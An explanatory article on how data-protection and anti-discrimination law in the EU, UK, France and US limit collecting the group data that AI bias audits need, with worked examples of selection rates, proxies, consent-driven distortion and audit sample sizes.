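# Legal limits on collecting the data needed to audit and align AI systems

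## Why a bias audit needs to know who belongs to which group

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Such a system can turn down one group more often than another, or make more mistakes about its members, even if nobody designed it to. A bias audit checks for this by comparing the system's decisions or errors between groups. The auditor needs a record of who belongs to which group, but the law often forbids or discourages keeping one.

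The groups in a bias audit share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age, religion or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. A person's race or religion is also personal data, which European law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. So a lender can be legally responsible for how it treats a group but lack the information it needs to check that treatment.

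Like bias audits, other work to evaluate and align AI systems can require personal data. To learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, somebody has to read their messages, which may contain names, diagnoses and family quarrels. Developers also train models on human feedback, such as ratings, corrections and conversations. This feedback is a training signal (data that determine which behaviour a model produces more or less of), and much of it concerns identifiable people. The need for personal data is easiest to see in a bias audit, because the arithmetic is short.

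### What the audit computes

The simplest quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for a person's group, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

selection rate of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = approved members of a ÷ all applicants in a

The auditor then compares groups by division:

impact ratio of group a = selection rate of a ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

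New York City requires an annual audit of this kind for automated hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires both calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Under the four-fifths or 80 percent rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A model approves 480 people from A and 80 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and their ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, well under four-fifths.

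Without the group labels, the auditor knows only that 560 of 1,000 applications were approved, an overall rate of 56%. A model that approved 56% of each group (448 of A and 112 of B) would produce the same total. Knowing that 200 of the applicants belong to group B, for example from census figures, doesn't help much. The lender could have approved nobody in B and 70% of A, or everybody in B and 45% of A, and the total would still be 560.

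Incomplete demographic data causes a milder form of this problem. New York City's rule requires auditors to exclude people of unknown sex or race from the calculation and publish their number. In the city's example, a tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates was 0.84. The auditor excluded 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 100 of them were Black applicants of whom the tool had selected 20, and none of the rest were white, the true ratio would be 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

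Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. For that the auditor needs the outcome, Y, where Y = 1 means that the applicant would in fact repay. Two error measures are standard:

true positive rate of a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a), the share of a's good borrowers whom the model approves

false positive rate of a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a), the share of a's bad borrowers whom the model approves

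The gap in each is a subtraction, for example:

gap in true positive rates = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

(Credit modellers often code default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the names around.)

In the loan example, suppose that 600 people in A and 100 in B would repay, and that every approval went to one of them. The true positive rate is then 480 ÷ 600 = 80% in A and 80 ÷ 100 = 80% in B, and the false positive rate is zero in both. The gap in approval rates comes entirely from a difference in the share of people who would repay. But if 150 people in B would repay, the same 80 approvals give B a true positive rate of 53%, which is 27 points lower than A's. Some good borrowers in B are then denied loans that equally good borrowers in A receive. The impact ratio is 0.67 in both cases.

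A low ratio between groups' approval rates does not prove discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) objects to the ratios lenders usually report because low approval rates may only reflect differences in creditworthiness. Equal rates don't prove fairness either. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company passes the ratio test, and the people it hired carelessly then build up a bad track record for their whole group. Error rates would expose the company, but even the most accurate possible model will generally have unequal error rates when groups differ in how often they repay. Error rates are also hard to measure in lending, because a lender rarely learns whether the people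 it rejected would have repaid. An auditor therefore has to use several of these measures together and argue about what explains the results, and every measure requires group membership, G.

### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A model that never receives a protected attribute such as race still needs a bias audit, because it can discriminate through proxies, which are pieces of information such as a surname or postcode that correlate with the attribute. Researchers call withholding the attribute "fairness through unawareness", and many people at first assume it makes an audit unnecessary.

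In a modified version of the loan example, the model has no group column and uses only the district where an applicant lives. It approves 70% of applicants from the north of the city and 30% from the south, regardless of their group.

| | North | South | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 420 of 600 | 60 of 200 | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Group B | 35 of 50 | 45 of 150 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Approval rate | 70% | 30% | 56% |

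The whole disparity returns, at the original 60% and 40%, because three quarters of group A live in the north and three quarters of group B live in the south.

An applicant's district alone is a weak clue to their group. Living in the south is three times as common in B as in A, so learning that an applicant lives there triples the odds that they belong to B, from 1:4 to 3:4 (a probability of 43%). Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses this multiplier, the Bayes factor, to test whether an input works as a proxy. But clues accumulate, and two more of the same strength, each independent of the others within each group, would raise the odds to 27:4 (87%). *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, where one website visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex but hundreds of visits together allow a good guess. When a dataset has many such features, a model trained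 without the attribute will tend to find the same information in the remaining columns and make essentially the same decisions. Some proxies are also hard to anticipate, such as photographs of the retina, from which researchers have predicted sex with very high accuracy.

A developer might then try to remove the proxies as well, but finding them requires the group labels, or at least estimates of them. The "three quarters" in the example is a share of each group, so computing it requires knowing who is in the group. Removing proxies also reduces accuracy, because a proxy is often useful for legitimate reasons. Sharma, who works for the American lender Upstart, mentions the length of an applicant's credit history, which can help predict repayment but can also reveal the applicant's age.

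Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 using an underwriting model with no access to race or sex. If the model had priced risk correctly for every group, the loans should have been about equally profitable across groups. Instead, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The researchers traced part of these gaps to errors in estimated risk. A model they trained on the platform's own inputs rated Black borrowers as safer than they proved to be, and women as riskier.

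The evidence is limited because it covers one lender, the platform withheld its actual risk score, and the researchers had only estimates of race and sex, based largely on names. Still, someone who assumed that any bias must disadvantage Black borrowers would have been wrong about this lender's pricing, and could not have found out without some kind of group label.

### Two kinds of discrimination

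American law separates disparate treatment, treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The nearest terms in EU law, direct and indirect discrimination, are only roughly equivalent. For example, American lawyers usually describe disparate treatment as intentional, while direct discrimination in the EU does not require a discriminatory motive.

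Fairness through unawareness is only a partial defense against a claim of disparate treatment, since some lawyers and researchers argue that relying on a close proxy for group membership is also disparate treatment. It does not protect against a claim of disparate impact. The lender that decides by district uses a neutral rule, but its ratio is 0.67, so it would have to justify the rule. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business justification that courts have accepted in American credit cases.

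Two US federal agencies have moved against the doctrine of disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer credit, issued a final rule that ends the doctrine's use in enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Two civil rights and community groups sued over the rule in October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. In employment, the Justice Department has declared that liability for effects alone is unconstitutional, but employers can still be liable under federal statute and under state and local laws, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*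 (2026).

Even if disparate impact disappeared from federal law, auditors would still need to compare groups. The law firm Ogletree describes this kind of analysis as a statistical method rather than a legal theory, and notes that plaintiffs can also use data to prove disparate treatment.

### Bans on asking, holding and using

People often say that a company "can't have" data on race, and this runs together three kinds of legal limit.

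A ban on asking stops an organisation from asking people directly about the attribute. For example, American credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race or sex.

A ban on holding or processing data applies regardless of their source, even if the organisation bought them or a customer volunteered them. The main example is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other matters unless an exception applies.

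A ban on use restricts what information can go into a decision. For example, American fair lending law prohibits a lender from feeding an applicant's race into the model that sets the interest rate. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and sex would have corrected the errors in their risk model, but they note that it would be illegal for a lender to do this.

In practice, one of these limits can apply without the others. An American mortgage lender may have its applicants' race on file but may not base a decision on it. The online platform could not ask its borrowers about race, but it could estimate race from their names, so an audit went ahead. A European bank that wants to store its customers' ethnicity for an audit needs an exception to Article 9 even if the data will never be used in a lending decision.

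Confusing the rules on holding data about group membership with the rules on using it leads to mistakes. A compliance officer who reads a ban on using the data as a ban on holding it may delete the only records anyone could use to detect a disparity. A developer who has lawfully collected the data for an audit may assume that it can also go into the model.

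## The European ban on processing sensitive personal data

Article 9 of the GDPR is usually the main obstacle for a European organisation that wants to run a bias audit. It bans the processing of sensitive personal data, and "processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, including storing it without using it.

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data. These are data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

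The GDPR's list of sensitive data omits sex and age, although EU law forbids discrimination on both. A company can therefore compare how its model treats men and women, or the young and the old, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It needs an exception to the ban to process data on the other grounds in the EU's equality directives (ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation).

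Article 10 has a separate rule for data on criminal convictions and offences. Only an organisation that is under the control of a public authority, or authorised by a statute that contains safeguards, may process such data. Article 10 has no list of exceptions and does not mention consent. The rule affects audits of tools that predict reoffending, because the outcome Y in the error-rate formulas is itself a criminal record. An independent auditor who had obtained everyone's ethnicity would still need legal authority to process the criminal records used to compute the error rates.

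Article 9 is partly a measure against discrimination. A Council of Europe resolution of 1973 already advised that "information which might lead to unfair discrimination should not be recorded". Past misuse of such information also lies behind the ban. The law professor Lokke Moerel notes in *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* that several European countries' population registers helped the Nazis to persecute Jews and Roma. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes withholding such information as preventive protection, since an employer that never learns who is Muslim cannot act on it. But this protection works badly when the employer's model can infer the same information from postcodes.

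### The recruiter's options

Suppose a recruiter uses a model to pick the fifty best of several thousand application letters. Half of the applicants have an immigrant background, but none of the fifty do. If background had no bearing on the selection, that would happen about once in a quadrillion tries, so someone should investigate. But the recruiter doesn't know about the disparity, because they never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

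The example comes from a 2023 paper by two Dutch legal scholars, now a chapter of van Bekkum's thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is also a Dutch version, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). To audit its model, the recruiter needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), six of which are worth examining.

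| Exception | Does it need a further statute? |
|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | No, but a statute can take it away |
| (b) Employment and social protection law | Yes, or a collective agreement under national law |
| (e) Data the person has manifestly made public | No |
| (f) Legal claims | No |
| (g) Substantial public interest | Yes |
| (j) Research or statistics | Yes |

The other four concern medical emergencies, the members of non-profit bodies, health care and public health. (A pending EU proposal would add an exception for sensitive data left over in AI training sets, which is a different problem.)

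Explicit consent is the obvious way around the ban, but it must be specific, informed and freely given, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will count against them. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that applicants' consent is generally invalid.

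They suggest fixing this by asking rejected applicants for their ethnicity after the vacancy has closed, when refusing can no longer affect whether they get the job. However, an audit also needs the ethnicity of the people the recruiter hired, who are now its employees and may still feel pressure to agree. Some people in both groups will also decline.

Refusals can distort the measured disparity when people's willingness to answer depends on whether they were invited to an interview. Suppose 800 majority and 200 minority applicants apply, and the model invites 240 and 40 of them. The rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. If half of the minority applicants refuse to answer regardless of how they fared, the recruiter still sees 20 invitations among 100 people, and the ratio is unchanged. But rejected people may be less willing to help. If only half of the rejected minority applicants answer,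 and 80% of everybody else, the recruiter sees 32 invitations among 112 minority applicants. That is a rate of 29%, and the ratio rises to 0.95. Most of the disparity disappears from the data even though 75% of all applicants answered.

The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" helps even less. An applicant who mentions a Turkish student association on a CV has shared that information only with the recruiter. The EU Court of Justice also reads the exception narrowly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), it held that people who click "like" on a website make that information public only if they have deliberately chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. Some applicants do state their ethnicity on public profiles, but they are not a random sample of all applicants.

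The exception for defending legal claims covers actual or imminent disputes, so a recruiter can't rely on it to collect data just because it worries about being sued for discrimination. But under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, which, as Moerel points out, is hard without data. By the time the exception applies, the recruiter may have to reconstruct the ethnicity of people who applied two years ago.

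The exceptions for substantial public interest and for research or statistics both require an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. Fighting discrimination is in the public interest and an impact ratio is a statistic, but without such a law a recruiter cannot use either exception for an audit. The employment exception has the same limitation. For example, a Dutch statute uses it to let employers process health data when they help sick employees return to work, but this does not cover auditing a screening model.

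A recruiter that finds an exception to the ban still needs one of the legal grounds that Article 6 of the GDPR requires for processing any personal data, most plausibly its "legitimate interests". It must also follow the rest of the regulation.

### The 2023 argument and the replies to it

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument that the GDPR generally blocks such audits has five premises:

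1. To test a model for ethnic discrimination, an organisation must know people's ethnicity.
2. Article 9 bans recording ethnicity, and it also bans inferring it.
3. The exceptions form a closed list, and one must read them restrictively.
4. Consent is usually invalid when the organisation has power over the person.
5. The remaining exceptions either require a concrete legal dispute or need a statute, and in 2023 neither the EU nor any member state had a statute for auditing AI systems.

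The drafting history supports them. While the EU was negotiating the GDPR, its Fundamental Rights Agency suggested stating explicitly that organisations may collect special category data to combat discrimination. Lawmakers did not adopt the suggestion.

Several equality lawyers disagree, and one has called for "myth busting" on the subject, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no detailed argument for that view in the literature. Moerel provides one in a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, arguing that the GDPR permits employers to monitor ethnic diversity and that those who cite it as an obstacle increasingly seem to be avoiding scrutiny. Moerel quotes a statement in EU guidelines that the GDPR "establishes conditions" for collecting ethnic data. That is true, but the dispute is about whether a recruiter can meet those conditions.

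To address the problem of consent, Moerel proposes that the survey should be voluntary, every question should offer "I choose not to say", and the employer should not be able to see who answered or what they said. An outside company can collect the replies and pass on only totals. This removes much of the fear of retaliation, but it suits a diversity survey better than a bias audit. A recruiter could calculate selection rates from two anonymous headcounts by group, one of the applicants and one of those invited. Calculating error rates, however, requires linking each person's group to the model's decision and the eventual outcome.

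The claim that no member state has a suitable statute is the weakest premise. Lawyers from several countries contributed to Moerel's post, and some of the laws they describe come close:

- In Ireland, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows employers to process ethnic data for statistical purposes, with safeguards and without identifying anyone where that is feasible.
- In Germany, employers may take positive measures against discrimination, and the German contributor reads this as permission to collect the data that show where measures are needed.
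- In the Netherlands, an organisation may process the countries of birth of people, their parents and their grandparents in order to remedy a group's disadvantage, unless the person objects.

None of these laws mentions AI, and the Dutch one requires the employer to show first that the group is at a disadvantage, which may be what the audit is meant to find out. Still, an Irish recruiter has at least an arguable case.

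Moerel also argues that the EU's rules on sustainability reporting will in effect oblige large companies to collect ethnic data, and so provide the missing legal basis. The argument is weak, because the draft standard that Moerel discusses requires figures on gender but not on ethnicity, and no longer requires companies to count employees from vulnerable groups.

Some auditing is possible without ethnic data. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2024) mentions an audit of a Dutch government model that selected students for grant fraud checks. The auditors had no sensitive data, so they tested whether the model disadvantaged groups that are not legally protected. Van Bekkum accepts that such a test can give a first impression, but it cannot show whether the model disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

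The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Moerel accepts that most member states have no specific statute and that consent is the only practical option for most employers. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that consent can work where there is no power imbalance. They mainly disagree about the workplace, and Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius have the better case on job applicants. Even the Spanish contributor to Moerel's post advises employers not to collect ethnic data during recruitment or probation unless a collective agreement provides for it.

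The EU has since passed the statute that some companies lacked. Van Bekkum treats the AI Act's exception for bias detection, now in Article 4a, as the kind of law that the public-interest exception requires. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) likewise finds that a company can correct ethnic bias in recruitment and comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act if it meets all of the AI Act's conditions.

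In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a short summary of their paper, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that they kept changing their minds about whether such an exception is a good idea, and they leave the choice to politicians. A file on ethnicity can leak, the police can demand it, and a marketing department can find a use for it. Some companies might claim to be auditing when they only want the data. A company that does find a disparity may not know how to fix it.

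### When an inferred attribute is sensitive data

The ban may still apply if the recruiter estimates ethnicity from surnames instead of asking people. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interprets such words broadly.

The leading judgment is the CJEU's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), known as OT. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the country's ethics commission published the declarations online with the name of each person's spouse or partner. The issue, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts it, is whether the fact that Mr X lives with Mr Y counts as data about Mr X's sexual orientation.

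The Court decided that the ban covers data from which sensitive information can be inferred. Van Bael & Bellis's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a partner's name is not inherently sensitive, but readers can deduce something sensitive from it. One argument against this reading was that Article 9 speaks of data "revealing" ethnic origin but "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could mean a more direct link. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this argument because it would treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the resulting test, which is whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". The case for including inferences was already stronger for ethnic origin, because the text used "revealing" there.

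The Court went further in later judgments. In *Meta Platforms*, it held that records of visits to certain websites, such as a dating site for gay people, can be special category data whether or not the inference is correct and whatever the company's aim. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though a customer may be buying for somebody else. Some probability that the inference is correct is enough, so the recruiter can't avoid the ban by pointing out that its surname estimates are often wrong.

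The Court has not said how probable the inference must be. In the loan example, learning that an applicant lives in the south of the city raises the probability that they belong to group B from 20% to 43%. It is unclear whether living there "reveals" a person's group. Moerel proposes a test based on purpose, under which a birthplace or nationality is ordinary data until someone uses it to predict ethnicity. This test is sensible but hard to reconcile with the Court's view in *Meta Platforms* that the purpose is irrelevant.

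The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects and are based on special category data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) says it is unclear how far this restriction applies when a decision is based on a postcode that acts as a proxy for race.

The law may be harder on an auditor who checks a model for proxies than on a company whose model relies on one. An auditor who sets out to estimate ethnicity is processing ethnic data under any of these tests. A company whose model uses the postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, perhaps without anyone having noticed, can at least argue that it is processing only postcodes.

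In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) thinks sensitive data has become an unworkable legal category. Most privacy laws give sensitive data extra protection, but AI can infer sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary ones. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred such things as religion, health and sexual orientation, and points out that nobody can list the revealing data in advance because we keep discovering new inferences. If the law ignores inferences, a company can learn someone's religion from their shopping without touching any "sensitive" data, but counting them makes almost everything sensitive, so a supermarket needs an exception for its sales records.

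Some of Solove's numbers make inference sound easier than it is. Solove says one study identified people's race from their Facebook likes 95% of the time. The figure means that, given one Black and one white user, the model could tell which was which 95% of the time, which is easier than labelling a whole population correctly. On the same measure, the study scored only 65% for drug use, where random guessing would score 50%. But the argument doesn't depend on these numbers, and inference is improving.

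Solove's objection is stronger against the Court's test, which depends on what data could reveal, than against a rule about how people use the data. Moerel favours a rule based on use, and gives ethnic monitoring with strict technical safeguards as an example of a use that isn't sensitive. Such a rule would let the recruiter go ahead with its audit but stop an insurer from guessing customers' illnesses from their groceries. It would be better for auditors than current EU law.

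### Britain's statute for equality monitoring

The United Kingdom passed the kind of statute that Article 9 calls for, the Data Protection Act 2018, while it was still an EU member, and has kept it. The UK version of Article 9 lists the same categories, and paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Act gives employers a way to use the public-interest exception.

The paragraph permits processing that is necessary to check whether people of different ethnic origins receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. It also covers religion or belief, health and sexual orientation. The organisation doesn't need consent, but it must write a policy document that explains how it protects the data and when it deletes them. It may not use the data for decisions about a particular individual, or process them if this is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.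 People can object to the processing of their data.

In Britain, then, the recruiter can ask about ethnicity on its application form, store the answers separately and compare the model's invitation rates across ethnic groups. It can't look up an applicant's ethnicity and adjust that person's score. The statute doesn't require anyone to answer the question, so refusals like those that turned a ratio of 0.67 into 0.95 can still distort a British audit.

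Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa have exceptions comparable to Britain's. The Dutch government announced in 2020 that it intended to allow a similar exception for developing algorithms.

### What France permits instead of ethnic statistics

In France, by contrast, the prevailing view is that the state should not sort people into ethnic groups at all, because Article 1 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007, parliament passed an immigration bill with a provision permitting studies of the diversity of people's origins. The Constitutional Council struck down the provision on 15 November that year, partly because it was unrelated to the bill. The Council added that such studies may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

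Measuring ethnic discrimination is still possible in France, though people often assume otherwise. According to the French contributors to Moerel's post, the French data protection authority, CNIL, explained in 2012 what is allowed. Employers may ask people for objective facts such as their birthplace, nationality at birth and mother tongue, and their parents' birthplace and nationality. If necessary, employers may also ask how people identify themselves and how they think others see them. They must avoid any classification that resembles a list of races. CNIL has since issued a recommendation on diversity monitoring in companies, which Claeys & Engels, in *Diversity Monitoring in the Workplace*, describe as an attempt to balance equal opportunities with data protection.

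Parents' birthplace is a poor substitute for ethnicity in a bias audit. In the example of the recruiter's 1,000 applicants, the true ratio was 0.67. The 200 minority applicants could be Black, with half of them having parents born in France, for instance in Martinique, which is part of France. Of the 800 white applicants, 100 could have parents born in Portugal. If parents' birthplace doesn't affect invitation rates within each ethnic group, the model invites 20 of the 100 Black applicants with foreign-born parents and 30 of the 100 white ones, a combined rate of 25%. Among applicants with French-born parents, it invites 230 of 800, or 29%. The ratio between these two rates is 0.87, so the tool passes the four-fifths test.

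Asking people how others see them could capture much of what birthplace misses, since employers who discriminate react to what they see. But answers must be voluntary, and the survey should be entirely anonymous if there is no need to identify people. A French recruiter can probably learn that applicants who say others see them as Black receive fewer invitations, but it is much harder to find out whether the model rejected them by mistake.

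## The duty to collect little data and the need to measure bias

The principles in Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) apply to all personal data, so an audit must follow them even if it needs no exception to Article 9, such as a comparison of how a model treats men and women.

The principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Storage limitation allows it to keep data in a form that identifies people for only as long as the purposes require.

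Under Article 5, an organisation must be able to justify how much data it collects, why it collects it, and how long it keeps it, but unlike Article 9, Article 5 doesn't ban any category of data. Both articles can apply at once. A British employer that may lawfully ask about ethnicity for equality monitoring still may not ask for more detail than the monitoring needs.

### Whether auditing can be a purpose

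Minimisation can seem to rule out collecting audit data, and official guidance appears to support that reading. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* gives the example of a car-sharing company, which may ask customers for their name, address and credit card number, and perhaps whether they have a disability, but not for their racial origin.

Suppose a car-sharing company uses a model to turn away customers it considers risky, and wants to know whether the model rejects more Black customers than white ones. The company needs data on customers' racial origin to make that comparison, though not to lend them cars. What data is necessary depends on the purpose, so the question is whether an audit can be a purpose of its own.

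Article 5 does not rule out checking for discrimination as a purpose for collecting data. It has no list of acceptable purposes, and it would be odd to treat checking for discrimination that the law forbids as an illegitimate one. The UK's data protection regulator has published guidance on using special category data to assess the fairness of algorithms, which makes sense only if that purpose is legitimate.

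The company has to tell people about this purpose when it collects the data. It also has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and the Commission prefers anonymous data where they are good enough. As the previous section explained, anonymous headcounts are enough to calculate selection rates but not error rates. Minimisation therefore allows the audit but restricts which attributes an auditor records, in how much detail and for how many people.

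### Reusing old data and keeping it

A bank that already has its customers' dates of birth might want to use them to audit its lending model for age bias. According to the European Commission, a company that collected data under, for example, a contract may reuse them if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It should consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards it has. One safeguard is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers so that only someone with separately held information can link the data to a person.

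In the Commission's example, a bank may reuse a borrower's data to check whether the borrower qualifies for a better loan, but it may not share the data with insurance companies. An internal audit for age bias looks more like the first case, since the data stay in the bank and concern the same loans.

Article 5 of the GDPR treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. Audits may also benefit from this rule, because a selection rate is a statistic. But the GDPR's preamble describes statistical purposes as producing aggregate results that nobody uses for decisions about particular individuals. The rule therefore fits measuring a disparity better than reopening the applications of people the model rejected. It also deals only with purpose limitation. To reuse data on ethnicity, the bank still needs an exception to Article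 9, and that article's exception for statistics requires a statute.

Storage limitation is a bigger problem for repeated audits. The Commission wants organisations to keep data for the shortest possible time, and considers ten years too long for a recruitment agency to keep CVs. But a lender that makes five-year loans learns only after five years who has repaid, and it can't compute a true positive rate unless it still knows which group each borrower belonged to. A company can compare this year's selection rates with last year's using only last year's totals, but it needs the old applications if it wants to run a new model on them to see whether it would treat groups more equally.

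Article 5 permits longer storage of data that an organisation processes solely for statistical purposes. It doesn't give a number of years, so each organisation has to choose a limit and be ready to justify it.

### How many people an audit needs

An auditor who collects too few records can't distinguish a real disparity from chance. Suppose two groups have n people each, and both selection rates are close to p. Even if the model treats the groups identically, the measured gap between the rates will vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).

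By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a gap that exists. To achieve both, the true gap δ must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for n gives:

people needed per group ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

To detect a gap of 5 percentage points when selection rates are around 30%, the auditor needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² = 1,344 people per group. If the smaller group is 3% of applicants, the auditor needs a pool of 44,800 applicants to find 1,344 of its members.

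The formula assumes groups of equal size. An auditor who uses every available member of the larger group needs only about half as many members of the smaller one, and so about 23,000 applicants in total, but keeps the records of all of them. With equal groups, the auditor has to ask 44,800 people which group they belong to, but can then delete all but 2,688 records. It isn't obvious which design a regulator should regard as collecting less data.

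A recruiter with 5,000 applicants a year would need more than four years to collect data on 23,000 applicants, and almost nine to reach 44,800. If it deletes its records after one year, it has data on only about 150 members of the smaller group and can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. Suppose its model selects 30% of the majority and 23% of the minority for interviews. The impact ratio is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths test, but a significance test on one year's data would miss the disparity about half the time.

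### What stops companies in practice

Companies often lack data on race, and the law is only one reason. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people in 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or knew the rules on demographic data. Most worked for technology companies, and 80% were in the United States.

Almost all participants said that access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had its users' sex and age, and often used them to look for bias. Few had data on race, except in employment, health care and sometimes finance. One participant who worked in social media said that whenever the team did an assessment, people asked, "Where's race?"

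This looks like the effect of Article 9, which covers race but not sex or age. Yet few participants thought that the GDPR completely prohibited collecting such data. Their companies mostly preferred to avoid the risk, and participants gave several reasons:

- Privacy and policy teams asked whether the need to measure something outweighed users' privacy concerns, and many requests for new data got no further.
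- Lawyers worried that the company would find discrimination it had no plan to fix, and that the records would then turn up in a lawsuit.
- Companies feared bad publicity. One manager imagined the public asking why a company already in trouble over data now wanted to know their race.
- Some policy teams saw no reason to look. A researcher who reported that a product worked badly for one group was asked why the team was testing for it when no policy covered it.

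The first of these reasons looks like legal compliance, because data minimisation requires a test of necessity. But a team that applies the test only to the product's purpose will nearly always conclude that data on race is unnecessary, as in the car-sharing example.

The interviews can't show how much each reason matters, because the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, only four participants had legal or policy roles, and most described decisions others had made. The interviews do show that changing the law would not be enough to make every company start auditing.

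### Fifty years of minimisation in the US government

American federal agencies have had a duty of data minimisation since the Privacy Act of 1974, which allows them to collect only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their work. The Act also generally forbids them to share a person's records with each other without that person's written consent. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency that wants to add a question to a form usually has to invite public comments and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

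In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied how agencies coped. They examined ten agencies that handle many claims, all 25 available plans that agencies had filed in response to the order, and 531 public comments.

None of the ten agencies systematically collected demographic data that it could link to a programme's results. Agencies named the lack of such data as an obstacle in 21 of the 25 plans, but about half of the plans offered at most a partial or generic remedy.

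The housing department recorded the race of people who received disaster grants but not of those it turned down, so nobody could calculate selection rates by race. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not obtain the Census Bureau's data on race for routine use, so the Treasury used statistical estimates of race instead.

The Department of Agriculture used a poor method to fill gaps in its data on race. In 2018 and 2019 it paid farmers $25 billion to compensate them for a trade dispute, and fewer than a third of the recipients reported their race. The department's software would not accept a blank, so employees recorded the race of the rest based on their appearance, although the department had banned this practice in 2011.

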